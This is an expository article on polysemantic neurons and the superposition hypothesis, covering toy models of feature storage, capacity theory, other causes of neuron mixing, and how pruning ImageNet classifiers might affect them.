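# Superposition, polysemantic neurons and pruning: theory and tests on ImageNet networks

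## Neurons with several meanings, and what pruning removes

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in a trained neural network that responds to several unrelated things. Such neurons occur in image classifiers, in language models and, under another name, in the brain. They make it harder to work out what a network has learned, because their activity could reflect any of the things they respond to. The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, so neurons have to represent more than one property.

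Engineers prune a trained network by deleting part of it to make it smaller or faster, and they can remove a surprising amount before accuracy suffers. If crowding mixes the meanings of neurons, pruning should change the mixture in some way. Several groups have looked for that change in image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

### Neurons, channels and directions

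An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and outputs a score for each class. It computes these scores through a stack of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its own weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels.

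Most of these networks are convolutional. They apply each small set of weights at every position in the image, producing a grid of values called a channel. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses "neuron" only for a single position on that grid. Later work on mixed meanings mostly calls the whole channel a neuron, or unit, because the weights are the same at every position.

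*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) studies a network whose third convolutional layer has 384 channels. At any one position in the image, the layer's state is therefore a list of 384 numbers, or a point in a 384-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. Each channel, or neuron, is one axis of this space. A direction in the space is any weighted combination of neurons, such as equal parts of channel 10 and channel 200.

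A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle, a floppy ear or a wheel. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that features correspond to directions, the first of three claims they labelled speculative. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave this hypothesis a more exact form in *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which each feature has its own direction and a layer's activations are the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues offer three working definitions and rely on one of them without insisting on it.

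When a feature's direction lies along an axis, one neuron responds to that feature alone, and researchers call the neuron monosemantic. There is some reason to expect this alignment, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately and so distinguishes the axes from other directions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also report that single neurons look interpretable more often than random directions, though random directions often do too. Neither point guarantees that a given neuron is monosemantic.

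### ImageNet and four networks

The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, plus 50,000 validation images for testing. Around a hundred of the classes are breeds of dog, and networks trained on it accordingly develop a great many dog neurons. Four designs matter for the pruning experiments:

- AlexNet (2012) has five convolutional layers and then three fully connected ones, in which every neuron reads every value from the layer below.
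- GoogLeNet (2014), also known as InceptionV1, runs filters of several sizes side by side in each block and stacks their outputs.
- ResNet-50 (2015) has 50 layers, with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output.
- DeiT (2020) is a vision transformer. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and alternates between mixing information across patches and running a small two-layer network on each one. The hidden values of that small network usually count as its neurons.

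GoogLeNet is easy to misidentify because it is also called InceptionV1 and exists in two versions. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that the GoogLeNet in the PyTorch software library includes batch normalisation, a rescaling step that the original lacked. A unit number from one version does not identify the same unit in the other.

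### A neuron for cats and cars

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is unit 55 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e (4e:55), which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

*Feature Visualization* first showed what unit 4e:55 responds to. The method starts from random noise, computes how changing each pixel would raise the unit's activation, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in that direction until a picture emerges. A single run gives one picture, which may show only one of the things that activate the unit. So the researchers produced several pictures at a time and added a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. For 4e:55, the pictures showed cats, foxes and cars. The researchers set these next to real photographs that activate the unit.

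Olah and colleagues argue that the unit does not detect a property shared by cats and cars, because the optimised pictures show cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Everything in such a picture is there because it raised the activation, so whiskers would not be expected if the unit detected smooth, rounded surfaces. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, similarly argues that if the unit detected "sleekness", pictures of snakes and ferrets should also activate it. The site says researchers have run experiments of this kind and found that only cats and cars work, but it cites none, and the foxes in the 2017 pictures do not quite fit that finding.

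The evidence that 4e:55 is polysemantic is good, but it depends on people's judgment of images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that pushing generated images to be varied can add unrelated details, such as eyes. This is a problem for a unit that supposedly detects cat faces, because the eyes may come from the method. The real photographs guard against this error. But looking at images can't rule out that everything the unit responds to shares a property for which people have no concept. In a comment on the post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a reader imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and studies a direction that tracks entropy. Entropy rises both when things get warmer and when two separate gases mix, so the researcher wrongly classifies the direction as polysemantic.

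In an earlier case, Nguyen and colleagues visualised a neuron in the first fully connected layer of an AlexNet variant and got an image that looked like a scuba diver blended with a turtle. The 15 images that activated the neuron most included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks, so they suggested that it might be a "something underwater" neuron. They tried two other visualisation methods on neurons of this kind, but neither settled whether such neurons really respond to several distinct things.

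Neurons that respond to varied pictures of one thing are also a separate case. The output neuron for "grocery store" in the same network responds to rows of produce and to a storefront seen from the car park. These images look different but belong to a single concept, so the neuron has several facets but only one meaning.

Researchers observed neurons with several meanings before they had a settled word for them. Black and colleagues credit Nguyen's paper and *Feature Visualization* as perhaps the first to identify such neurons explicitly in convolutional image classifiers. *Feature Visualization* (2017) described them as "strange mixtures of ideas". *Zoom In* (2020) used the word "polysemantic", which recalls the linguists' term for a word with several senses. Neuroscientists call the same thing mixed selectivity. The term "superposition" also has a precedent in research on language. *Linear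 Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) described the senses of a word as lying in linear superposition within the single vector that a language system assigns to it.

### The superposition hypothesis

Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, spread over several neurons, and letting these directions overlap slightly. Each neuron then responds to the several features it helps represent.

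The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is present, the layer responds as if others were faintly present too. Interference stays low as long as the features seldom occur together. Olah and colleagues found an apparent example in GoogLeNet. Layer mixed4c has a clean car neuron, which responds to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer has no matching neuron, and the car feature is spread over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Since few photographs show both a car and a dog, later layers can still distinguish the two. Olah and colleagues take this as a sign that the mixing doesn't happen because the two concepts are hard to separate, since the network had already separated them. Elhage and colleagues later produced superposition deliberately in very small networks trained on artificial data.

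Neurons with several meanings make a network harder to interpret, and the difficulty multiplies from layer to layer. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features, and nobody can consider them separately.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues for keeping the two ideas separate. Polysemanticity is the observation that some neurons respond to several features. Superposition is one explanation of it, which assumes that features are directions and that a layer has more features than dimensions. A layer with a thousand neurons and only ten features could still have polysemantic neurons if the ten directions did not line up with the neuron axes. The post's author has no concrete example of this from a real network and thinks superposition probably accounts for a substantial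 share of polysemanticity. The distinction still affects how to read almost every pruning experiment. A study that scores how interpretable neurons look before and after pruning measures something close to polysemanticity, but it does not measure superposition because it does not count features.

### How pruning works

Pruning starts from a trained network, which the literature calls the dense network. The first step is to score every weight by how much the network seems to need it. The simplest score is the weight's magnitude, |w|, on the assumption that a weight close to zero does little. Wanda, a method that researchers introduced in 2023 for large language models, also takes into account what flows through the weight:

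score = |w| × ‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the overall size of the input activation that the weight multiplies, measured over a sample of data. The two scores can rank weights differently. For example, one weight might be 0.5 with an input of size 0.1, and another 0.1 with an input of size 2. Magnitude pruning removes the weight of 0.1. Wanda scores them 0.05 and 0.2, so it removes the weight of 0.5. Wanda also compares weights only with others that feed the same neuron, so every neuron loses the same share of its inputs. Magnitude pruning often ranks the weights of a whole layer or network together, so some neurons may lose far more than others.

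The second step sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero and keeps them there. Unstructured pruning does this to individual weights, while structured pruning removes entire channels or neurons, along with every weight that leads into or out of them.

For the question of mixed meanings, the most important distinction is whether pruning removes individual weights or whole neurons. In the original AlexNet, each of the 384 channels in the third convolutional layer has 2,304 incoming weights. If unstructured pruning removes 90 percent of them evenly, each channel keeps about 230. The layer still has 384 channels, and its activation space keeps all its dimensions. Unstructured pruning leaves the number of neurons unchanged except at extreme levels, where a neuron can lose every incoming weight and its output becomes constant. Structured pruning of half the channels leaves 192 neurons and halves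 the number of dimensions.

Researchers can prune a network in a single step, called one-shot pruning, or over several rounds with some training in between, called iterative pruning. Removing 20 percent of the remaining weights in each round leaves about 11 percent of the original weights after ten rounds. Iterative pruning takes more computation but usually preserves accuracy better, because training adjusts the remaining weights before the next round.

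Accuracy usually drops after heavy pruning, and there are two common ways to recover it. Finetuning continues training from the surviving weights' current values. The lottery ticket procedure, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018, resets the surviving weights to their values at the start of the original training, or shortly after it, and then retrains the pruned network. The later values work better for larger networks such as ResNet-50. A finetuned network starts with the dense network's features and modifies them, while a reset network has to learn most of its features again with fewer connections. If the reset network's neurons end up with fewer meanings, that shows how sparse connections affect what a network learns, rather than how cutting inputs changes neurons that already have several meanings.

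Finetuning can change what neurons respond to even when no weights have been removed. A fair comparison therefore needs a finetuned control, a dense network that receives the same extra training without the pruning.

### Three kinds of sparsity

Papers on superposition and papers on pruning both use the word "sparse" constantly, and they mean different things by it.

| Kind | What is mostly zero | What determines it |
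| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature sparsity | The value of one feature, across many inputs | How often the property occurs in the data |
| Activation sparsity | The outputs of a layer's neurons, on one input | The weights and the input together |
| Weight sparsity | The weights of the network | Pruning, or training that drives weights to zero |

If whiskers appear in two photographs out of a hundred, the whisker feature has a sparsity of 98 percent, and changing the network cannot alter that. Pruning sets weight sparsity directly, but its effect on activation sparsity cannot be known in advance. A neuron with 90 percent of its incoming weights at zero may still be active on every image, because its activation depends on the sum of its remaining weighted inputs.

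Elhage and colleagues found that superposition in toy models increases as features become sparser, meaning that they appear in fewer inputs. This doesn't imply that pruning must increase superposition, because pruning doesn't change the photographs, and whiskers are as rare in them as before. Someone who reads "sparser" as "with fewer weights" will draw that conclusion by mistake.

Pruning changes the parts of the network that build features. Removing whole channels leaves fewer neurons, so if crowding causes mixing, each remaining neuron should have to represent more features, unless some features disappear along with the channels. Removing individual weights leaves the same number of neurons but fewer connections between them. The network might then lose its less useful features, leaving more room for the rest, or it might keep nearly all of them in a cruder arrangement. It is therefore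 unclear how removing weights should affect mixing, even if crowding causes it.

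## How storing more features than neurons produces mixed neurons

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real image classifier, so their number can't be compared directly with the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues instead built small, artificial networks and chose the features themselves. These toy models show that a network can store more features than it has neurons, when it does so, and how this affects its neurons.

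### The toy model

The input to the toy model is a list x of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the feature sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m hidden values, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a grid of weights with m rows and n columns. Column i, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i in the hidden layer. To read feature i back, the network takes the dot product of h with Wᵢ (it multiplies matching entries and adds the results), adds a bias bᵢ, and applies the ReLU. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix WᵀW is Wᵢ·Wⱼ, the overlap between features i and j. A perfect readout would need ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which is impossible when n exceeds m because an m-dimensional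 space contains at most m mutually perpendicular directions.

Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Importance represents how much a feature helps with the task. A floppy-ear feature would probably be important in an ImageNet classifier, which has to distinguish many dog breeds.

### Benefit and interference

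It helps to start without the final ReLU. Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier analysis of linear networks to show that the loss then behaves like the sum of two terms:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first term, called feature benefit, is zero for a feature whose direction has length 1 and equals Iᵢ for a feature that the network doesn't represent. The second term is interference, which grows with the overlap between directions.

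If a network has two hidden dimensions and five equally important features, storing two features along perpendicular directions and ignoring the other three gives a total of 3. Spreading all five evenly around the plane at length 1 removes the first term, but the squared overlaps add up to 7.5. Shortening the five directions lowers the total to 3 at best. As the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains, this limit holds in general because WᵀW has rank at most m, and no matrix of rank m comes closer to the n-by-n identity matrix than a squared distance of n − m. Storing extra features can therefore match the total from dropping them but never lower it. When importances differ, it is best to give the m dimensions to the m most important features, and a linear model does this.

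Making every feature rarer doesn't change the outcome for a linear model. A single active feature is enough to disturb the readings of the others, so the benefit of storing extra features and the interference they cause shrink in the same proportion.

The ReLU breaks that proportion. When features are rare, most inputs that contain anything contain a single feature. For a single feature at full strength, the loss is

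Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

A negative overlap now causes no error, because the ReLU turns the false reading into zero. A small positive overlap also causes no error if the bias is negative enough to cancel it.

Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, two features stored in one dimension, with W = [1, −1]. Each feature is on with probability p and otherwise off. A hidden value of 1 means the first feature is on, −1 means the second is, and 0 means neither. This fails only when both are on, because they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always treating the other as off gives an error of p. Sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever p is below one half; at p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 instead of 0.05. A linear readout of the same hidden value explains at most half the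 variance of either feature, however rare they are.

### Five features in two dimensions

With five features, the same method produces a pentagon. The five directions, numbered in order, have length 1 and lie 72 degrees apart in the plane. The overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for directions two steps apart. Setting every bias to −0.309 exactly cancels the overlap between neighbours.

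| Feature | Reading when only 1 is active | After bias and ReLU | Reading when 1 and 3 are active | After bias and ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| 3 | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.309 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, every false reading disappears, but the true reading shrinks to 0.691. Lengthening all five directions to about 1.2 and setting the biases to −0.447 restores it to exactly 1 and keeps the other readings at 0. The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues found in trained networks lie slightly outside the unit circle for this reason.

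When features 1 and 3 are both active, the network's output misses both and shows feature 2, which is absent. Features 1 and 3 each lower the other's reading by 0.809, and both readings end at zero. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.309 from each, which is enough to keep its reading above zero after the bias is added.

Neighbouring pairs don't have this problem. With 1 and 2 active, both read 1.309 before the bias and 1 after it, and the other three read zero. Five of the ten possible pairs are therefore safe, and the other five are unsafe. If each feature is present independently with probability p, there are p/(1 − p) inputs with an unsafe pair for every input with a single feature, so the pentagon works well only when features are rare. At p = 0.05, there is one unsafe pair for every 19 single features. At p = 0.5, unsafe pairs are as common as single features, and half of all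 inputs contain three or more features.

Elhage and colleagues saw this when they trained networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two hidden dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

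The arrangement also depends on which features occur together. In further experiments, features that always appeared together ended up at right angles where there was room, and side by side where there wasn't. Features that never appeared together pointed in opposite directions. The car feature that GoogLeNet spreads over dog neurons fits this pattern loosely, since cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph.

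### How many features can be active at once

The pentagon works when one feature is active, but only for some pairs of active features. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) study how the number of features that can be active at once grows with the size of the layer. They simplify the problem by treating each feature as either on or off, and they count a readout as successful if the output is positive for exactly the features that are on.

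They prove that some choice of biases works for every combination of up to k active features exactly when every feature meets one condition. The sum of the feature's k largest positive overlaps with other features and the sizes of its k − 1 most negative ones must be less than the squared length of the feature's direction. For the pentagon and k = 1, the sum is 0.309, which is below the squared length of 1. For k = 2, it is 0.309 + 0.309 + 0.809 = 1.427, so no choice of biases works for all pairs.

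Larger layers can handle more active features at once, but how many more depends on whether the readout must work for every combination or just most of them. Suppose 50 features share 25 neurons, and every pair overlaps by the same amount, 1/7, the smallest possible. The theorem guarantees that the readout works for any combination of up to three active features, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues show an example where it works with six in a layer of this size. In general, for d neurons and n features, the guarantee covers every combination of up to roughly √d active features. If the active features are chosen at random, the readout is very likely to work for a number of them up to the order of d/log n, which is far more than √d in a wide layer.

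The larger figure assumes that features switch on independently, but in photographs fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together, so a real layer's tolerance could be lower. The result also doesn't show that training finds these arrangements, which mathematicians choose or draw at random.

### Ignored, shared or dedicated

The toy model either does not represent a feature, stores it along a shared direction, or gives it its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues mapped when each outcome occurs in a model with two features and one hidden dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and varied how often each feature occurred from every input to one in a hundred. They trained ten networks for each combination.

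The boundaries between the states were sharp. Each way of storing the features has its own loss, which changes smoothly as the features become rarer, and the best arrangement switches abruptly where two loss curves cross. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with freezing water. They also found one in the pentagon. When they made one of its five features gradually rarer, the others moved towards it and the pentagon stretched. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement became two opposite pairs, with the rare feature dropped.

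The positions of the boundaries depend on the set-up. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, reproduced the maps and found that they looked quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the smallest case exactly, leaving out the biases, and found a further state in which both features point in the same direction, so the network can't tell them apart. This can happen when both features are common and important.

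"Shared" covers many degrees of sharing. To measure them, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is the direction Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. A feature in an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the pentagon, the squared overlaps with the other four features sum to 1.5, so each feature has 1/2.5 = 2/5. The five together use up the two available dimensions. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, the values clustered at fractions such as 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, which correspond to tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs and pentagons, respectively.

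### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) define capacity in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, and Shi and colleagues show that it is the same quantity. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities of all features can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so the question of which features share dimensions becomes one of how to divide a limited total among them.

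Suppose each extra bit of capacity for a feature reduces the loss by less than the bit before. The best allocation then gives some features a fraction of a dimension each, so they have to share, and the next bit of capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount, λ, for all of them. A feature gets a full dimension to itself if extra capacity would still reduce the loss by more than λ at that point. It gets no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss by less than λ. If returns increase instead of diminishing, each feature gets either a full dimension or nothing, and no features share.

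To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues solve a model that computes a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², using fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares its input. How the model divides its dimensions among features depends on their kurtosis, k, which measures how much of a variable's variation comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. At or below that value, the features with the largest weights vᵢ each get a dimension and the rest get none. Above it, a feature gets a full dimension if vᵢ is greater than a threshold λ, gets none if vᵢ is less than 2λ/(k − 1), and shares dimensions with other features if vᵢ is in between.

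If a feature is usually zero and otherwise equally likely to be +a or −a, its kurtosis k is one divided by the probability that it is present. Sharing becomes worthwhile once features appear in fewer than a third of inputs, and the range of importance over which features end up mixed widens as they become rarer. If they appear in 5 percent of inputs, k is 20, and a feature can be up to 9.5 times less important than the cutoff for a full dimension and still get part of one. At 1 percent, the factor is almost 50.

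In this model, important features are guaranteed their own dimension, but not their own neuron. Rotating the hidden layer doesn't change the sum of squares, so nothing in the task makes those dimensions line up with neurons.

The budget also explains the simple fractions in the toy model. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) study the matrix WWᵀ, which has one row and one column per hidden dimension and describes how densely the features fill each direction. A feature's dimensionality equals its squared length divided by the density along its direction. For the pentagon, the density is 2.5 in every direction, which again gives 1/2.5. Ivanov and colleagues prove that when features use the toy model's whole budget, they separate into groups. Each group spreads evenly over its own subspace and doesn't interfere with the others, so p features of equal length in a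 subspace of q dimensions each have a dimensionality of q/p.

The polygons may not appear outside the toy model. The quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues also uses all of its capacity, but it puts the features that share dimensions into one large group with little visible structure. Ivanov and colleagues add that saving space isn't always the reason features share dimensions. A network might place the days of the week in a common plane because their cyclic order is useful, and separating them into independent features would lose that order.

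### When a neuron counts as mixed

So far the toy model has directions but, strictly speaking, no neurons to call mixed, because the features each hidden value responds to depend on an arbitrary rotation. Rotating the pentagon by any angle changes the two hidden values but leaves the overlaps and every output of the network the same. At one angle the second hidden value does not respond to feature 1, and at another it responds to all five features.

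The question becomes meaningful once a nonlinearity sets the axes apart. In a third model, Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

A rotation now changes what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has a privileged basis, and they mostly reserve the word "neuron" for its axes. These neurons include the channels of a convolutional network and the hidden values in the small two-layer networks inside a transformer, but not the vectors a transformer passes from one block to the next.

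They trained this model with ten features and five neurons, making each feature three quarters as important as the one before. For each level of sparsity they trained 1,000 networks and kept the best:

- With features present at least half the time, each of the five neurons represented one feature.
- With features present between 20 and 50 percent of the time, the three most important features still had a neuron each, and the next three shared two neurons.
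- At 5 to 8 percent, the five neurons represented eight features and every neuron was mixed.
- At 4 percent or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons.

This is the step from superposition to polysemantic neurons that the hypothesis depends on. It also shows that one layer can contain both clean and mixed neurons, with the most important features in the clean ones.

Elhage and colleagues point out a flaw in their own model. Its task is to copy the input, which the hidden ReLU only makes harder. If the hidden layer has a bias, the network shifts all its neurons into the range where the ReLU passes inputs through unchanged. A better test would use a task that requires the nonlinearity.

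### Computing with shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues chose the absolute value as the task. Features now range from −1 to 1, and the network has to output |x| for each one. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious solution takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons would serve 20 features. They trained a network with 40 neurons on 100 features. When features were present at least 30 percent of the time, every neuron served a single feature. At 10 percent, slightly mixed neurons appeared. At 1 percent, many neurons still served a single feature, but others were highly mixed. At 0.1 percent, all of them were highly mixed.

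Part of the mechanism can be seen in a small network. Suppose a neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and writes to output A with weight ½ and output B with weight 2. When A is 1, the neuron's value is 2, so output A correctly receives 1 but output B receives an error of 4. When B is −1, the neuron's value is ½, so output B correctly receives 1 and output A receives an error of only ¼. Nearly all the interference is therefore from feature A to output B. Whenever A is positive, a second neuron pushes output B below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero. Together, the two neurons do something useful that is hard to see by looking at either one.

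Later work gives mixed evidence on whether training readily finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues report that a 2025 experiment by Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply the ReLU to 100 features, and that the result had a lower loss than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues showed that the experiment's design had added a linear mixture of the features to the target. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, also in 2026, trained on the task without the mixture and found that the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. Sharing returned when they replaced the squared error with higher powers of the error, which penalize large errors more heavily. Each feature then used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features. Whether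 neurons share a computation seems to depend on the task and the loss function as well as on sparsity.

There are also limits on how much a layer can compute, however it was trained. Micah Adler and Nir Shavit derived such limits in 2024, and Shi and colleagues set them out with their conditions. In one example, a network has d′ outputs, each indicating whether a particular pair of inputs are both on. The same architecture must be able to produce these outputs in any order by changing only its weights. There are d′! orders (d′ × (d′ − 1) × … × 1), so the weights must hold on the order of d′ log d′ bits to specify one. This remains true even if the network is allowed to fail on a fixed share of the relevant inputs, as long as that share is below half.

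A network with a fixed number of layers and m neurons in each has on the order of m² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m has to grow at least as fast as √(d′ log d′). Specifying just the order of a million outputs takes about 18.5 million bits, so a single square layer with one bit per weight would need about 4,300 neurons. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit, with on the order of √d′ log d′ neurons. Computing new features takes far more neurons than storing existing ones. When few features are active at once, storing d′ of them takes a number of dimensions that grows only with log d′.

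This distinction matters for pruning because the basic limit on computation is the number of weights. Removing individual weights lowers that limit without changing the room for storing features. Adler and Shavit interpret their result as a limit on compression. Shi and colleagues caution that applying it to a pruned network would require showing that the network's task meets the result's assumptions. There is good reason to doubt that an image classifier's task does, because a classifier must compute one particular function, which may have a much shorter description than an arbitrary ordering.

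A fixed task can indeed be done with a much smaller network. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes the AND of every pair of inputs at once. It connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and gives it a bias of −1, so that the neuron fires when at least two of its inputs are on. The average of the neurons connected to both inputs in a pair indicates whether both are on. Every neuron is mixed by design. For d inputs, the number of neurons grows only with the eighth power of log d, but that power is about 25 billion for a million inputs, so we can learn little from the result about networks of realistic size.

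### What carries over to real networks

Elhage and colleagues list several observations that agree with their models. Mixed neurons often sit in the same layer as clean ones. In GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), the share of mixed neurons rises with depth. The toy model can explain this, because rarer features are more likely to share neurons, and later layers detect more specific things, which appear less often. A floppy ear, for example, appears in far fewer places than an edge at a certain angle. Elhage and colleagues also report that neurons in the first two-layer network of a language model are often extremely mixed, and suggest that these neurons distinguish between very rare features, such as the word "die" in English and "die" in German.

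In the absolute-value model, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its main feature, while its weaker activations would come from a mixture of features. Researchers have seen the same pattern in language models. Anyone who judges a neuron only by the inputs that activate it most will tend to miss the other features it responds to.

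This is decent support, but weaker than it may look. Elhage and colleagues give no figures for the trend in GoogLeNet, and they did not measure how rare the features in its layers are. Depth changes many things besides rarity. Several different theories could also fit the broad patterns used in the comparisons.

Language models provide a more quantitative check. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2025) used a toy model with strong superposition to predict that loss should fall in proportion to 1/m as a network's width m grows (an exponent of 1). The fit to openly available language models gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, which is close to the prediction. However, the analysis looked for superposition only in the models' output layer and treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature.

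Other extensions remain guesses. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition and the mix of clean and mixed neurons to generalise, but are much less sure about the polygons. They also predicted that mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each input, would have less superposition, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this. In the toy model, vulnerability to small, deliberately harmful changes to the input more than triples as superposition forms. Evidence from larger image networks relies on indirect measures, which give conflicting results on whether training a network to resist such changes reduces the number of features it represents.

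The theory depends on the importance and sparsity of features, and the biggest gap is that Elhage and colleagues say they don't know how to estimate either in real networks. Without those estimates, nobody can say which side of a phase boundary a given layer of GoogLeNet is on, or how far it would have to move to cross one. Counting mixed neurons doesn't answer this either, because mixing can have other causes, and Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much of it in a trained network comes from superposition.

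## Other causes of mixed neurons, and what each predicts about pruning

Crowding can give neurons mixed meanings, but so can other causes, some of which occur in layers with plenty of room. These causes lead to different expectations about pruning.

### Two features, two neurons, no crowding

The simplest example has two features, A and B, and two neurons. If A uses the first neuron and B the second, both neurons are monosemantic. Shi and colleagues rotate this arrangement by 45 degrees, so that the neurons compute

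n₁ = 0.707A − 0.707B

n₂ = 0.707A + 0.707B

Both neurons now respond to both features, so anyone inspecting them one at a time would call them polysemantic. But the directions of A and B, (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707), are still at right angles, so the two features fit in two neurons without interfering. The next layer can recover A exactly as 0.707(n₁ + n₂) and B as 0.707(n₂ − n₁).

Because of cases like this, Shi and colleagues use Prieto and colleagues' 2026 definition of superposition, which refers to directions instead of neurons. Under this definition, a set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's and a single decoder can recover every feature's value to within a chosen tolerance. The rotated pair fails the overlap condition. Meeting both conditions doesn't prove that a layer is crowded, since two features can overlap even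 in a layer with a thousand dimensions. To show crowding, researchers have to recover more features than the layer has dimensions.

A ReLU makes the rotation less likely, because it sets n₁ to zero whenever B is larger than A. B at full strength then gives the same two values (0 and 0.707) as A and B each at half strength. Adding a bias of 0.707 to the first neuron, or lining the features up with the neurons, removes the ambiguity. But training favors these changes only weakly when features are rare, because the error occurs only when both are present. If each appears independently in 1 percent of inputs, both appear in one input out of 10,000.

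### Collisions at the start of training

A network starts with random weights, so each feature is slightly better connected to some neurons than to others. Two features can start out best connected to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen both connections instead of moving one feature to another neuron. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied this effect, known as incidental polysemanticity. According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte's team used simplified models with at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have had its own neuron. Noise, or a penalty that encourages sparse activity, could still keep features together on one neuron. Lecomte and colleagues also observed the effect in trained models.

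Such collisions could be common even in wide layers. If each of 100 features is assigned to one of 1,000 neurons at random, each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron. About five pairs will therefore collide, even though some 900 neurons remain unused. Doubling the width only halves the number of collisions. Training doesn't assign features purely at random, so the real number could be higher or lower.

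The network can still tell two colliding features apart on a linear neuron if one raises the neuron's value and the other lowers it. Such a pair meets both conditions of the definition above, even though the layer has hundreds of spare neurons. Overlap between two directions is therefore not enough to show that a layer had too few neurons.

### Protection against noise

Mixing can also make a layer more reliable. Suppose a layer has four neurons for two features, A and B, and any two of the neurons may fail. If two neurons carry A and two carry B, the layer loses a feature when both neurons carrying it fail, which happens in two of the six possible cases. If the neurons instead carry A, B, A + B and A − B (ignoring the ReLU), any two of them are enough to recover both features, so the layer keeps both features in all six cases. Half of its neurons are mixed, even though it has twice as many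 dimensions as features and the two feature directions are at right angles.

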